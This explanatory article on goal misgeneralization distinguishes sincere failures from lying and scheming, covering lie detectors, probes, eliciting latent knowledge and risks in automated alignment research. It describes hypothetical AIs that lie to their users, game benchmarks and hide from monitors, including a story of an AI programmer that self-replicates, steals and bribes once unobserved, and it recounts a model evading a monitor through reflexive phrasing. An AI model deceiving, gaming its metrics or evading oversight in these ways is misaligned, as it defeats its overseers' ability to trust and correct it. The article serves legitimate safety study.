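# Misgeneralized goals that an AI system does not recognize as flawed

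## What a misgeneralized goal is, and how a sincere failure differs from scheming

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, even though the feedback it received in training was correct. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers of modern systems supply examples or rewards rather than writing those goals down for a machine to execute, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Often more than one goal would have earned the same score, and the difference does not show until circumstances change and the goals lead to different actions.

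An AI system can pursue the wrong goal without recognizing that it is wrong. Much of the worry about AI systems concerns deception, in which a system understands what its developers want, prefers something else and hides this. A system that doesn't recognize its goal as flawed has nothing to hide, so a method that looks for signs of lying may find none.

### The agent that followed its partner

The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization*, in which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent in a simulated world, a far simpler system than today's language models. They took the agent from an earlier project at their company, DeepMind. It had learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards.

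The agent moved through a three-dimensional landscape of obstacles and coloured spheres. It had to visit the spheres in a hidden order, which was chosen at random at the start of each episode. It earned a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each incorrect one. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often walked the route, then dropped out at a random point. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route once it was alone. After training, it usually visited the spheres correctly on its first try, without the penalties of exploring by trial and error.

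After training, the researchers swapped in an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it too, was penalized repeatedly, and scored far below a policy that moved at random. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have followed the bot to the first two spheres, detected the penalty and started to explore.

The agent received reward for correct visits and never for following its partner, so the reward was not at fault. Training also included a side task of predicting the partner's relative position. This may have made the partner more prominent in what the agent learned, but it did not reward following either. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe the failure as behaviour they did not design.

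The researchers built most of their other examples on purpose. In one, an agent on a grid earned rewards for apples and penalties for colliding with monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although shields had never earned it a reward. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not do this. In another example, the researchers gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions with two unknowns each. The model was supposed to ask for the unknown values and then compute the answer. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues point out that such cases are poor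 evidence of how often goals misgeneralize in practice, because they designed them to go wrong.

### Lost skill and faulty reward

Shah and colleagues' exact definition starts with two versions of a model, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, that both score well on the training data but act differently in some new setting. Which version training produces depends on chance and on the leanings of the learning algorithm (its "inductive biases"). A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

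An earlier definition, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), covered only reinforcement learning agents that retain their capabilities but pursue the wrong goal. The 2022 definition applies to any learning system, and also requires that the model could have done what was intended. Neither definition specifies how badly a system must score to count as a case, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes.

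An agent with a misgeneralized goal is still capable, which separates it from one that is merely incompetent. When the DeepMind team flipped the sphere agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. That is also a failure to generalize, but a fairly harmless one, because an agent that stands still or wanders usually scores 0 or 1, whereas the agent following the anti-expert got a large negative score. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans by using one component to predict the results of its actions and another to rate them. Better predictions make the agent less clumsy, but if the ratings are skewed, they also make it better at reaching the wrong goal.

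Researchers can tell the two failures apart in an experiment by building situations where the intended goal and a suspected substitute (a "proxy") call for different behavior, then scoring the agent on both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses this method. An agent that scores badly on the true goal but well on the proxy has kept its skills. The method works only if someone suspects the right proxy beforehand.

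Faulty reward is a different problem, called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*, in which the feedback itself favours something the designers did not want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and might therefore hide things under tables. In one formal definition, a proxy reward is "hackable" if one way of behaving scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The sphere agent's reward had no such defect. Its training left the goal open because following the partner had always meant visiting the spheres in order.

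This distinction can be hard to apply to real systems, even though it is sharp in theory. InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. If the people who rated its answers in training would have preferred a refusal, this looks like goal misgeneralization, because the model learned to be informative from innocent questions and stayed informative when the questions were harmful. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that they had disagreed about such answers. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

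### Lies, schemes and sincere failures

None of these definitions mentions what the system believes. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it, and it is hard to say what it would mean for the sphere agent to believe or not believe in its route. The question is more meaningful for language models, because they make statements about their work and their aims that researchers can compare with what else the models say and do. A model's *belief* here means what researchers take it to hold true, based on its context, its answers when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood, or what its training required it to learn.

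A *lie* is a statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses this definition and notes that it is broader than everyday usage, which usually also requires an intent to deceive. But the paper also requires that the model know, in the context where it lies, that it is lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) similarly does not count a falsehood as deception if the AI produced it because it did not know the truth.

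*Scheming* has a broad and a narrow sense. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the broad sense, in which an agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The paper allows that an agent can sometimes misbehave, for instance by hacking a reward, without being a schemer. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) similarly defines scheming as "covert misalignment" and treats unconcealed misalignment as at most "scheming-related". Carlsmith uses the narrow sense, in which a schemer is an AI that understands how its developers are training it and aims for high reward in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs.

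The choice of definition affects which AIs count as schemers. *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contrasts AIs that game their training with AIs that at some point take substantial steps to gain long-term power over their developers. The author tentatively guesses that about 60 percent of AIs that game their training would never take such steps, and that about half of those that do take them would not have gamed their training. The broad sense of scheming is more convenient for a comparison with honest error because it is defined by concealment, whatever the motive.

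Lying and scheming are both forms of *knowing failure*, which is flawed work or conduct that the model believes to be false, forbidden or unwanted. A model that claims to have finished a job it knows is half done fails knowingly, even if it has no further plan and so is not scheming. A *sincere failure* is flawed work or conduct that the model does not believe to be flawed.

Goal misgeneralization is not always a sincere failure. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned, before the COVID-19 pandemic, to book restaurants for a woman named Alice. During the pandemic, its misgeneralized goal leads it to keep pushing restaurants although it knows that she prefers video calls, and it lies to her that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. They expect the worst cases of goal misgeneralization to involve this kind of knowledge. Reward hacking can also happen with or without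 the model's knowledge.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI knowingly causes against the developer's intent, and classes harm that it causes without realizing it as "mistakes". The paper acknowledges that this definition of misalignment is narrower than usual. Most of the literature would call an AI that sincerely pursues the wrong goal misaligned, whereas this paper would call it merely mistaken.

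### Three things a model may fail to know

The statement "the model does not know that anything is wrong" can mean several things, which a hypothetical example helps separate. Suppose a company uses an AI research assistant to make its chatbots more honest. During training, human experts examined each chatbot at length and rewarded the assistant only when the chatbot had become more honest. Each time, the chatbot's score on an honesty benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, had also risen. The assistant has learned to raise the score, and believes that this is the same as making the chatbot more honest.

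Then the assistant receives a new chatbot whose score on an honesty benchmark can rise without the chatbot becoming more honest in other work. The benchmark consists of short factual questions, and the assistant trains the chatbot to admit doubt on questions like these. The score rises, and the assistant reports that the chatbot is now more honest. On long assignments, however, the chatbot still claims to have run checks that it skipped.

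The assistant is fictional, but real AI agents have done this kind of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents worked on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools could measure. The paper lists as a limitation that such evaluations are "only proxies for deployment misalignment". The fictional assistant doesn't know this about its own measurements, and its ignorance could take three forms.

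(a) The assistant may not know that its output is wrong. It believes that the chatbot has become more honest, and would stand by its report if questioned. An assistant with the intended goal could make the same error by misjudging the evidence, so an unnoticed error does not by itself indicate a misgeneralized goal.

(b) It may be able to state its goal but not know that its designers wanted a different one. If someone asks what it is working towards, the assistant answers "a higher benchmark score", because that is how it understands the assignment. This answer is accurate, and a listener who knows what the benchmark leaves out could spot the problem. But if someone asks whether it is doing anything its developers would object to, the assistant sincerely answers no.

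(c) It may not know that it has the goal. The assistant says, and believes, that it is trying to make the chatbot honest. Yet whenever one training method seems likely to produce a better score and another a more honest chatbot, it picks the one with the better score. Its description of its aims is false, but it isn't lying, and only its choices reveal its actual goal.

These forms of ignorance would often occur together, but not always. An assistant that cannot state its real goal might still notice the skipped checks, report them fairly, and go on choosing by the score.

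In experiments, models have acted on preferences they were unable to describe. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained an open language model to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character had hidden numerical weights on five attributes, such as the noise and the price of a washing machine, and the training data never stated the weights. Partway through training, the weights implied by the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights but at only 0.25 with the weights the model reported. Later in training these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything, so the inability was temporary, at least in that model. A model's ability to describe what it does can also decline with training. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports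 that fine-tuning raised a model's compliance with a constraint from 4 to 90 percent while its score for listing what it had to avoid fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. In both studies the researchers installed the preference or constraint on purpose, in a narrow setting, so the results make form (c) plausible for misgeneralized goals but do not demonstrate it.

A scheming assistant could submit an identical report. It would know that the chatbot still misrepresents its work and that the company would want to be told, but it would keep quiet to serve a hidden objective, perhaps to leave a weakness in the company's next chatbot that it could exploit. This would meet the broad definition of scheming. To meet Carlsmith's narrow definition, the assistant must also have performed well in its own training as a way to gain power later.

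The two assistants would differ mainly in what they do apart from the report itself. The schemer has reason to tamper with logs, steer reviewers away from the long assignments, and behave better when it thinks someone is checking. The sincere assistant has no such reason, so it would leave its logs alone and make the same choice whether or not anyone was watching. It would also have no motive to resist if a reviewer proposed a test on long assignments. An intermediate case is an assistant that lies by reporting success when it knows the score is misleading, but has no hidden objective beyond closing the task.

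### Cases in between

Some failures, such as motivated reasoning, are hard to classify as either knowing or sincere. Suppose the assistant finds a few long transcripts in which the chatbot invents checks, and writes a paragraph explaining why they are unrepresentative. The argument is weak, and the assistant would have rejected an equally weak argument for the opposite conclusion. There may be no clear answer to whether the assistant believes its conclusion.

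A model's written reasoning might not show whether it is scheming or failing sincerely. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit reward hacking, which is visible in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, from implicit reward hacking, in which the model writes plausible but fabricated reasoning that masks the exploit. Fabricated reasoning could be a cover story or a rationalization that the model accepts, and the two can look identical in the text.

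The other awkward case is a trained reflex. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to call the sky green might believe it, but might also have learned only a "conditioned reflex", producing that output for that input with no sense of asserting a falsehood. Similarly, if every report in the research assistant's training ended with a sentence announcing an improvement, the assistant may write that sentence because that is how reports end. Strictly, this counts as a sincere failure, since the assistant does not believe the report is flawed, but "sincere" suggests that it believes the report is sound, and it does not believe that either. Such cases are not unusual. When Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of *model organisms*, models that researchers had deliberately given a known flaw to test detection methods, they found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs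 they were supposedly lying about.

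## Why detecting dishonesty depends on what the model believes

A lie detector looks for statements that a model believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a response as containing a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts some statement s while the model M believes that s is false, written Bel_M(¬s | C). C is the context, meaning everything in the transcript before the response, including the model's own reasoning. The condition does not require s to actually be false. If the fictional research assistant reports success while believing that its training method has failed, the report is a lie even if the method has worked.

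A sincere failure is a false report that the assistant believes. Even a perfect lie detector should not flag it, because the assistant is not lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) deliberately exclude such cases in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. For example, they would not expect a detector to flag a model that gives a wrong answer about an event simply because its training data ended too early.

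Honesty training has the same limit. It rewards a model for reporting what it believes, and the sincere assistant already does that, so the training has nothing to correct. A trainer could reward true reports instead, but would then have to know which reports are true. For the assistant's work, that means knowing how the chatbot behaves on long assignments, and a trainer who knew that would already know about the error.

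Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, does not rely on what the model says, but researchers can use it to detect an intent to deceive only if something inside the model is reliably present during deception. Smith and colleagues point out that a system may deceive without containing any such thing. Their extreme example is a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might classify some of the replies as strategic deception, but a classifier reading the table's internals would find no pattern distinguishing them. A less artificial example is a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps arriving at it, even though no component represents that kind of attack.

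A model can also mislead an overseer without planning to. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned to summarize loan applications. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized explicit mentions of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had picked up a reflex to write more harshly about some nationalities, without being aware of why, than that it was scheming.

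This part of the argument applies only to methods that look for deception. A model that sincerely pursues the wrong goal may well represent that goal internally, and a method that looked for the goal itself could find it.

### Three tests of belief

All of this assumes that someone can tell what a model believes, which Hollinsworth and colleagues concede is difficult in general. They count a model as believing a statement if it passes any one of three tests.

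Sometimes the transcript contains clear evidence about whether a statement is true, such as a tool's output. If the research assistant has a log in its context showing that the chatbot skipped its checks, but writes that the chatbot ran them, the transcript alone is enough to count this as a lie.

A model's answers without pressure can be evidence of what it believes. In such cases, something in the context would push a model with this training to deny a statement, but the model very probably affirms it when researchers remove the pressure while changing as little else as possible. In one experiment, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions on which all ten answers agreed. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer. When a model went along with the hint, they counted its new answer as contrary to its belief.

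One reason to think a model believes a statement is that it did well on training data that it could do well on only by taking the statement to be true. This applies to well-known facts from the model's general training and to beliefs that researchers install on purpose.

If the evidence is in the context, anyone who reads the transcript can identify the falsehood. Otherwise, the reader also needs to know something about the model. For example, the same denial of a hidden goal is a lie if the model believes it has the goal and honest if the model does not have it.

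These tests are better at showing that a model lied than at showing that it was sincere. A model that passes none of them may still hold the belief, even though nobody has managed to elicit it. The context test can also classify carelessness as lying. If the assistant had the log but overlooked the relevant line, it would still count under the test as believing that the chatbot had skipped its checks. The training test may establish only a general belief. The assistant has surely absorbed the idea that benchmarks can mislead, but it may not believe that this one is misleading about this chatbot.

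The no-pressure test works only if the model's belief stays the same when the context changes, and Smith and colleagues found a case where it probably did not. They told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, a model from a different developer. Gemini then maintained that it was Qwen, and they found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. When they gave models openly fictional roles and then said the roleplay was over, the models almost always returned to their real identity. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed what Gemini believed, so its claim to be Qwen was honest but false. Comparing that claim with what Gemini says about itself in an ordinary conversation would have made it look like a lie.

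This assumes a practical view of belief, in which a system believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict what it does. On this view, a model can believe something in one conversation and not in another. Several attributions may also predict its behaviour equally well, in which case nothing further determines which is correct.

Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem that follows from the definition of a lie. Testing a lie detector requires examples of lies, and showing that an example is a lie requires showing that the model believed otherwise. That is already a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method can catch. Showing that a failure was sincere is similarly difficult, because ruling out a contrary belief would take a reliable lie detector.

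### A worked count

A hypothetical example illustrates how much a good lie detector could achieve if most flawed work were sincere. Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports, 100 of them flawed, and it knows about the flaw in only 20 of those. A detector catches 90 percent of the lies and wrongly flags 2 percent of the honest reports, which include the 80 sincere failures because the model believes them.

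| | Reports | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Flawed, and the model knows | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Flawed, and the model does not know | 80 | 1.6 | 78.4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 37.6 | 962.4 |

The detector clears 962 reports, and about 80 of them are flawed. That is 8.4 percent, compared with 10 percent of all reports before the check. A reviewer who looks only at flagged reports would find one or two sincere failures, and only because the detector flagged them by mistake.

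A better detector would hardly help. If f is the share of all reports that are flawed and k is the share of flawed reports that the model knows are flawed, even a perfect detector leaves a flawed share of f(1 − k)/(1 − fk) among the cleared reports. With f at 10 percent and k at 20 percent, that share is 8.2 percent. The proportion of flaws the model knows about matters far more. If the model knew about 80 of the 100 flaws and was sincere about the other 20, the original imperfect detector would reduce the flawed share to 3 percent.

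The count treats every flaw as equally bad, which favours sceptics of lie detection. Assuming someone deals with every flagged report, the detector prevents about 20 percent of the total harm if failures the model knows about are as harmful as those it doesn't recognise. It prevents about half if the known failures are five times as harmful, and 87 percent if they are a hundred times as harmful. So a person could accept the whole argument about belief and still put lie detection first if they expected the known failures to be much worse.

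### Questioning an honest model

An auditor could also interrogate a model about its work and aims, using a lie detector to check the answers. How much the auditor learns from a sincere model depends on what the model doesn't know.

An assistant that does not know its report is wrong will stand by it however often the auditor asks, and the detector will correctly find no lie. The auditor might learn more by asking how the assistant tested the chatbot. An honest assistant would say that it used short factual questions, but the auditor would still have to see why those are not enough.

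Questioning works best on an assistant that can state its goal and wrongly thinks its designers approve of that goal. The dishonesty detector then gives the auditor a reason to believe the assistant's answer. But the auditor has to ask what the goal is, not just whether anything is wrong.

If the assistant does not know that it has the goal, asking about its aims will not reveal it, and the auditor will get a false answer that the detector classifies as honest. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers, to detect lying from a model's internal activations. They acknowledge that the probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief".

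One of their experiments may show a model denying a goal that it did not believe it had. They trained the model to steer questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions marked the user as an enterprise customer. For users marked as free, they trained it to behave like the original model. The model told both kinds of user that it had no hidden goal. A probe flagged most of the denials to enterprise customers as dishonest, but almost none of the denials to free users. The researchers suggest that with free users the model takes on a different persona, which in a sense believes that it has no hidden goal. If they are right, an auditor who asked as a free user would have received a sincere denial from a system that was still steering its enterprise customers. But the experiment alone does not rule out that the probe simply missed lies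 that looked different inside the model.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model's computation may contain information that something is wrong even though its answers do not use it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a building called the SmartVault.

The core of the system is a predictor that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, such as closing a door or moving a robotic arm, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries the actions out. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and the system searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others produce equally good footage while letting a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera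 so that it still shows a diamond after the real one is gone.

To predict the footage correctly in the tampering case, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. In that sense it "knows" that the diamond is gone. But it has not lied to anyone, because its only job is to predict footage, and it has done so accurately. People want to find out whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues stress that this is a question about the outside world, and that answering it does not require settling what the AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

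Developers could try to solve this by adding a "reporter", a second part of the system that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They could train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answers. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A "direct translator" converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, while a "human simulator" reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. They give the same answers as long as people can tell what happened, so the training does not favour the translator. If the people who supply the answers make mistakes, it favours the simulator, which reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers once the system finds a form of tampering that people cannot spot. The translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports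 that it is still there.

This is the same ambiguity that makes goal misgeneralization possible. Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. One idea was to have a person operate the vault, plan the tampering, and then supply the correct answers. A reporter that simulated a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would still give those answers, but it would fail later on tricks that exploit something no person understands. They concluded that none of the better training sets they considered would be enough on its own in the worst case.

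It is hard to say whether the human simulator gives its wrong answer knowingly. According to Christiano and colleagues, the model most likely knows that its answer is wrong if it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The SmartVault meets that condition. But no pressure is distorting the answer, and the reporter would give the same answer however neutrally someone asked, so the no-pressure test gives no reason to call it a lie.

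The research assistant could be in a similar position. Suppose it can accurately predict what the chatbot will write on a long assignment, including claims about checks the chatbot never ran. Its report then conflicts with information it has. A method for eliciting latent knowledge could recover that information even though the assistant is not hiding anything, so better questioning may expose some sincere failures. The method would not help if the assistant had no information about how the chatbot behaves on long assignments. Christiano and colleagues accept a similar limit, since a person might sometimes come up with tampering that fools the AI too, and a perfect direct translator would then give the wrong answer.

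### Whether the dangerous failures are the knowing ones

Several researchers accept that honesty methods miss failures a model does not recognize, but think the failures most worth catching are those it does recognize. Shah and colleagues expect goal misgeneralization to be at its worst when a model tricks people into thinking it is doing what they want. Such a model must know that its actions are not what they intended, because otherwise it would have no reason to deceive them. Interpretability might reveal this knowledge. Debate, a training method that rewards AI systems for credibly exposing flaws in each other's actions, might also reveal it, since a second copy of the model would presumably know what the first one knows.

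Shah and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story about a future AI programmer. Its designers want it to write useful code, but it has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge", the button that accepts a proposed change. For a long time the best way to get clicks is to write good code, so nothing goes wrong. Then it learns that researchers are monitoring it and would shut it down if it did anything catastrophic. Once it is confident that nobody will notice, it breaks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to click. Shah and colleagues do not expect events to happen this way. In their story the system's goal stays the same throughout, and the catastrophe comes when it understands its situation well enough to hide what it is doing.

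Smith and colleagues add that the usual remedies may fail against a model that knowingly deceives. They contrast knowing deception with sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Sycophancy can do real damage, but developers can measure it in a chatbot's behaviour and probably train it away. A model that was deceiving strategically and understood that it was being tested might deliberately defeat the measurements, so detecting its intent would matter more.

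Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. The *strong hope* is that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95 percent that it does not believe it has some dangerous goal. Such claims would be useful because the most dangerous forms of misalignment may require awareness. To carry out a sophisticated plan over many separate runs without being caught, a model may need to know about its misaligned goal in many contexts. Evidence about what a model believes would also help to interpret an incident. A single dangerous action could be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, but a model that also held a misaligned goal would be more likely to try again.

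The *weak hope* is that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, even if they respond to something that only tends to accompany lying, such as general misbehaviour. The argument for accepting this is that the aim is to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. Cooney and colleagues also think it likely that someone could train a model that is not aware enough of its misaligned goals to report them, even if it is honest. They therefore consider it important to audit for undesired goals directly. Their own paper focuses on the strong hope, which they judged to be well beyond the detectors they tested.

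Even if the strong hope were fulfilled, showing that a model does not believe it has a goal would not show that it lacks the goal. The model could have the goal and be unable to report it.

The case for prioritizing knowing failures is strongest for harm that depends on concealment. The AI programmer could not steal billions of dollars with its overseers watching, so it had to know that they would object. But Shah and colleagues' reasoning shows only that a model which deceives people about its conduct must know that they don't want it. They expect failures without deception to be milder, but their reasoning does not establish this. The comparison with sycophancy also depends on developers knowing what to measure. Nobody is checking the research assistant's results on long assignments, so it has nothing to evade and could make the same error with one chatbot after another. It can pursue its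 benchmark score consistently across all of them as long as it knows that the score is its goal. It would need to know that the goal was unwanted only if it had to hide it.

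## The argument that sincere errors could lead to the release of a dangerous system

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describe how sincere failures could matter even if only an AI that hides its aims can do catastrophic harm. An AI doing safety research could make honest mistakes that persuade a developer to release the system it studied, a different AI that does hide its aims. A lie detector used on the AI researcher would find no deception, because its mistakes were sincere.

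The argument concerns a plan for handing alignment research over to AI. Developers would build agents that can do this research, then confirm that the agents are not scheming. The agents would help align the next, more capable system and write its safety assessment, which estimates how likely that system is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer would release the system, which would then join the agents in studying its successor. People would delegate more of the research at each step, hoping that no step is too large for the current agents.

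Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that looks convincing but contains serious errors that nobody has noticed, leaving the developers confident that they have succeeded. They set aside the possibility that agents might sabotage this research, and the possibility that nobody might find a way to align the next system, in which case the developers would at least know that they had failed.

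The argument assumes only that the agents are not scheming. They might still lie about their work. A lie detector could help with those lies, but not with errors the agents sincerely believe, like those of the fictional research assistant.

### How an error gets into the assessment

Researchers who want to make AI more capable can usually measure capability directly. They train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Nobody can safely test the alignment of a powerful system this way, because the direct test would be to put it where it could do serious harm and see what it did. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as answers to honesty tests, the behaviour of model organisms or the readings of probes. Someone then has to judge how much these results reveal about the system the developer wants to release.

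Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of it is systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria alone would not make a task hard to supervise. For example, it is hard to define what makes something a picture of a bus, but people recognize buses reliably, so they can train a model to do it too. They cannot judge as reliably whether an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model is relevant to a much larger one.

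Even tasks that look clear-cut involve judgements like this. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret the results and what to report. The research assistant made one of these decisions when it chose to test the chatbot on short factual questions.

When developers train agents on human judgements of research, they reward the agents for conclusions that seem right to the reviewers. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the agents learn it too. Reviewers with the same blind spot then check the finished research and miss the error, so it reaches the people writing the safety assessment without anyone having to lie.

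### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Human researchers also make mistakes that nobody catches, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect mistakes in research done by AI to be harder to find.

Training optimizes an agent's work for approval more heavily than a career in science optimizes a person's. Suppose an agent makes errors in ten of every hundred reports, and reviewers catch eight of the ten. If training removes those eight, the agent has improved a great deal, but the reviewers now catch none of the remaining errors, so a clean review is no longer evidence that the work is sound. This selection does not by itself add undetected errors, since there were two before training and two after. It would add some if the agent also learned to make weak work look strong.

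AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers could easily fix this, but they might not think to look for it. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might realize it is being tested from details in an AI-written test that a human reviewer would never check.

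A third reason is that agents resemble one another more than people do. Several agents may share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training process, so they may all make the same mistake for the same reason. Agents can also produce far more research than people, so a safety assessment might rest on a very large number of studies. That would create more opportunities for hidden connections between the studies and put reviewers under pressure to read quickly.

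Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. Aligning a system much more capable than any person might require unfamiliar concepts, or rules of thumb that an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. A reviewer could not find the error in an argument that relied on these, even with unlimited time.

Any of these problems could get worse once agents also design the metrics. At present, people mostly choose the metrics and agents try to improve the scores. If an agent designed a metric with a hidden flaw, every later study that used it would have the same flaw.

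These are predictions. Bowkis and colleagues report no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch errors in AI-made and human research, and they acknowledge that many errors by current models, such as overselling incomplete work, are still fairly easy to catch. Strange mistakes could also be easier to catch, since an odd error sometimes stands out more than a familiar one. The point about optimization seems the strongest, because it assumes only that developers train on approval and that reviewers sometimes approve bad work.

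### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each providing some evidence that a new system is not scheming. Together they seem to make scheming very unlikely. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the "persona selection model", which holds that training selects a character for the model to play. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be misleading.

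Illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that before the studies, the system is as likely to be scheming as not. A study always clears a safe system, but it also clears a scheming one 20 percent of the time. If all ten studies clear the system, the remaining probability that it is scheming is

a / (1 + a),

where a is the probability that all ten would clear a scheming system. If the studies are independent, a is 0.2 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.0000001. The remaining probability of scheming is then about one in ten million.

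Now suppose that all ten studies rely on an assumption with a 10 percent chance of being false. If the assumption is false, all ten clear the system whether or not it is scheming; otherwise, they work as before. This makes a equal to 0.9 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.1, which is almost exactly 0.1. The remaining probability of scheming is then about 9 percent, nearly 900,000 times the first answer.

| Studies that all clear the system | Probability of scheming if the studies are independent | Probability of scheming if they share the assumption |
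|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.1% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind barely reduce the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the possibility that the assumption is false. An eleventh study that was just as fallible but did not depend on the assumption would reduce the probability from 9 percent to about 2 percent.

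The shared assumption makes each study a little worse, since each now clears a scheming system 28 percent of the time, but the problem would remain without this loss of accuracy. If the studies were more accurate whenever the assumption held, so that each cleared a scheming system 20 percent of the time overall, ten of them would still leave a 9 percent probability of scheming. Someone who checked those studies one by one would find nothing wrong.

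The assumption is dangerous because nobody has noticed it. A person who knew about it could allow for it, as this calculation does. Some connections between papers are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. The connections can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out would fail at the same time.

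Developers might avoid the problem by basing the assessment on a few decisive studies. But if an agent chose those studies, the developers would have to trust its judgement about which ones were decisive, and they could not easily check that judgement either.

### Wrong research as a greater danger than scheming

Wentworth (2025) argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that undetected errors are more dangerous than scheming, a claim that Bowkis and colleagues do not make. He is criticizing "AI control", a field that looks for safety measures that would work even if an AI tried to defeat them. He thinks that scheming by early, roughly human-level systems accounts for only a small part of the risk. In his view, catastrophe is more likely to come from later systems far more capable than people, and the early systems matter mainly because developers will ask them how to make the later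 ones safe.

In the scenario he considers most typical, a company asks for a solution and gets "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The company cannot safely build one of the later systems to test the answer, and its safety team has little understanding of the problem. The company believes it has a solution and goes ahead.

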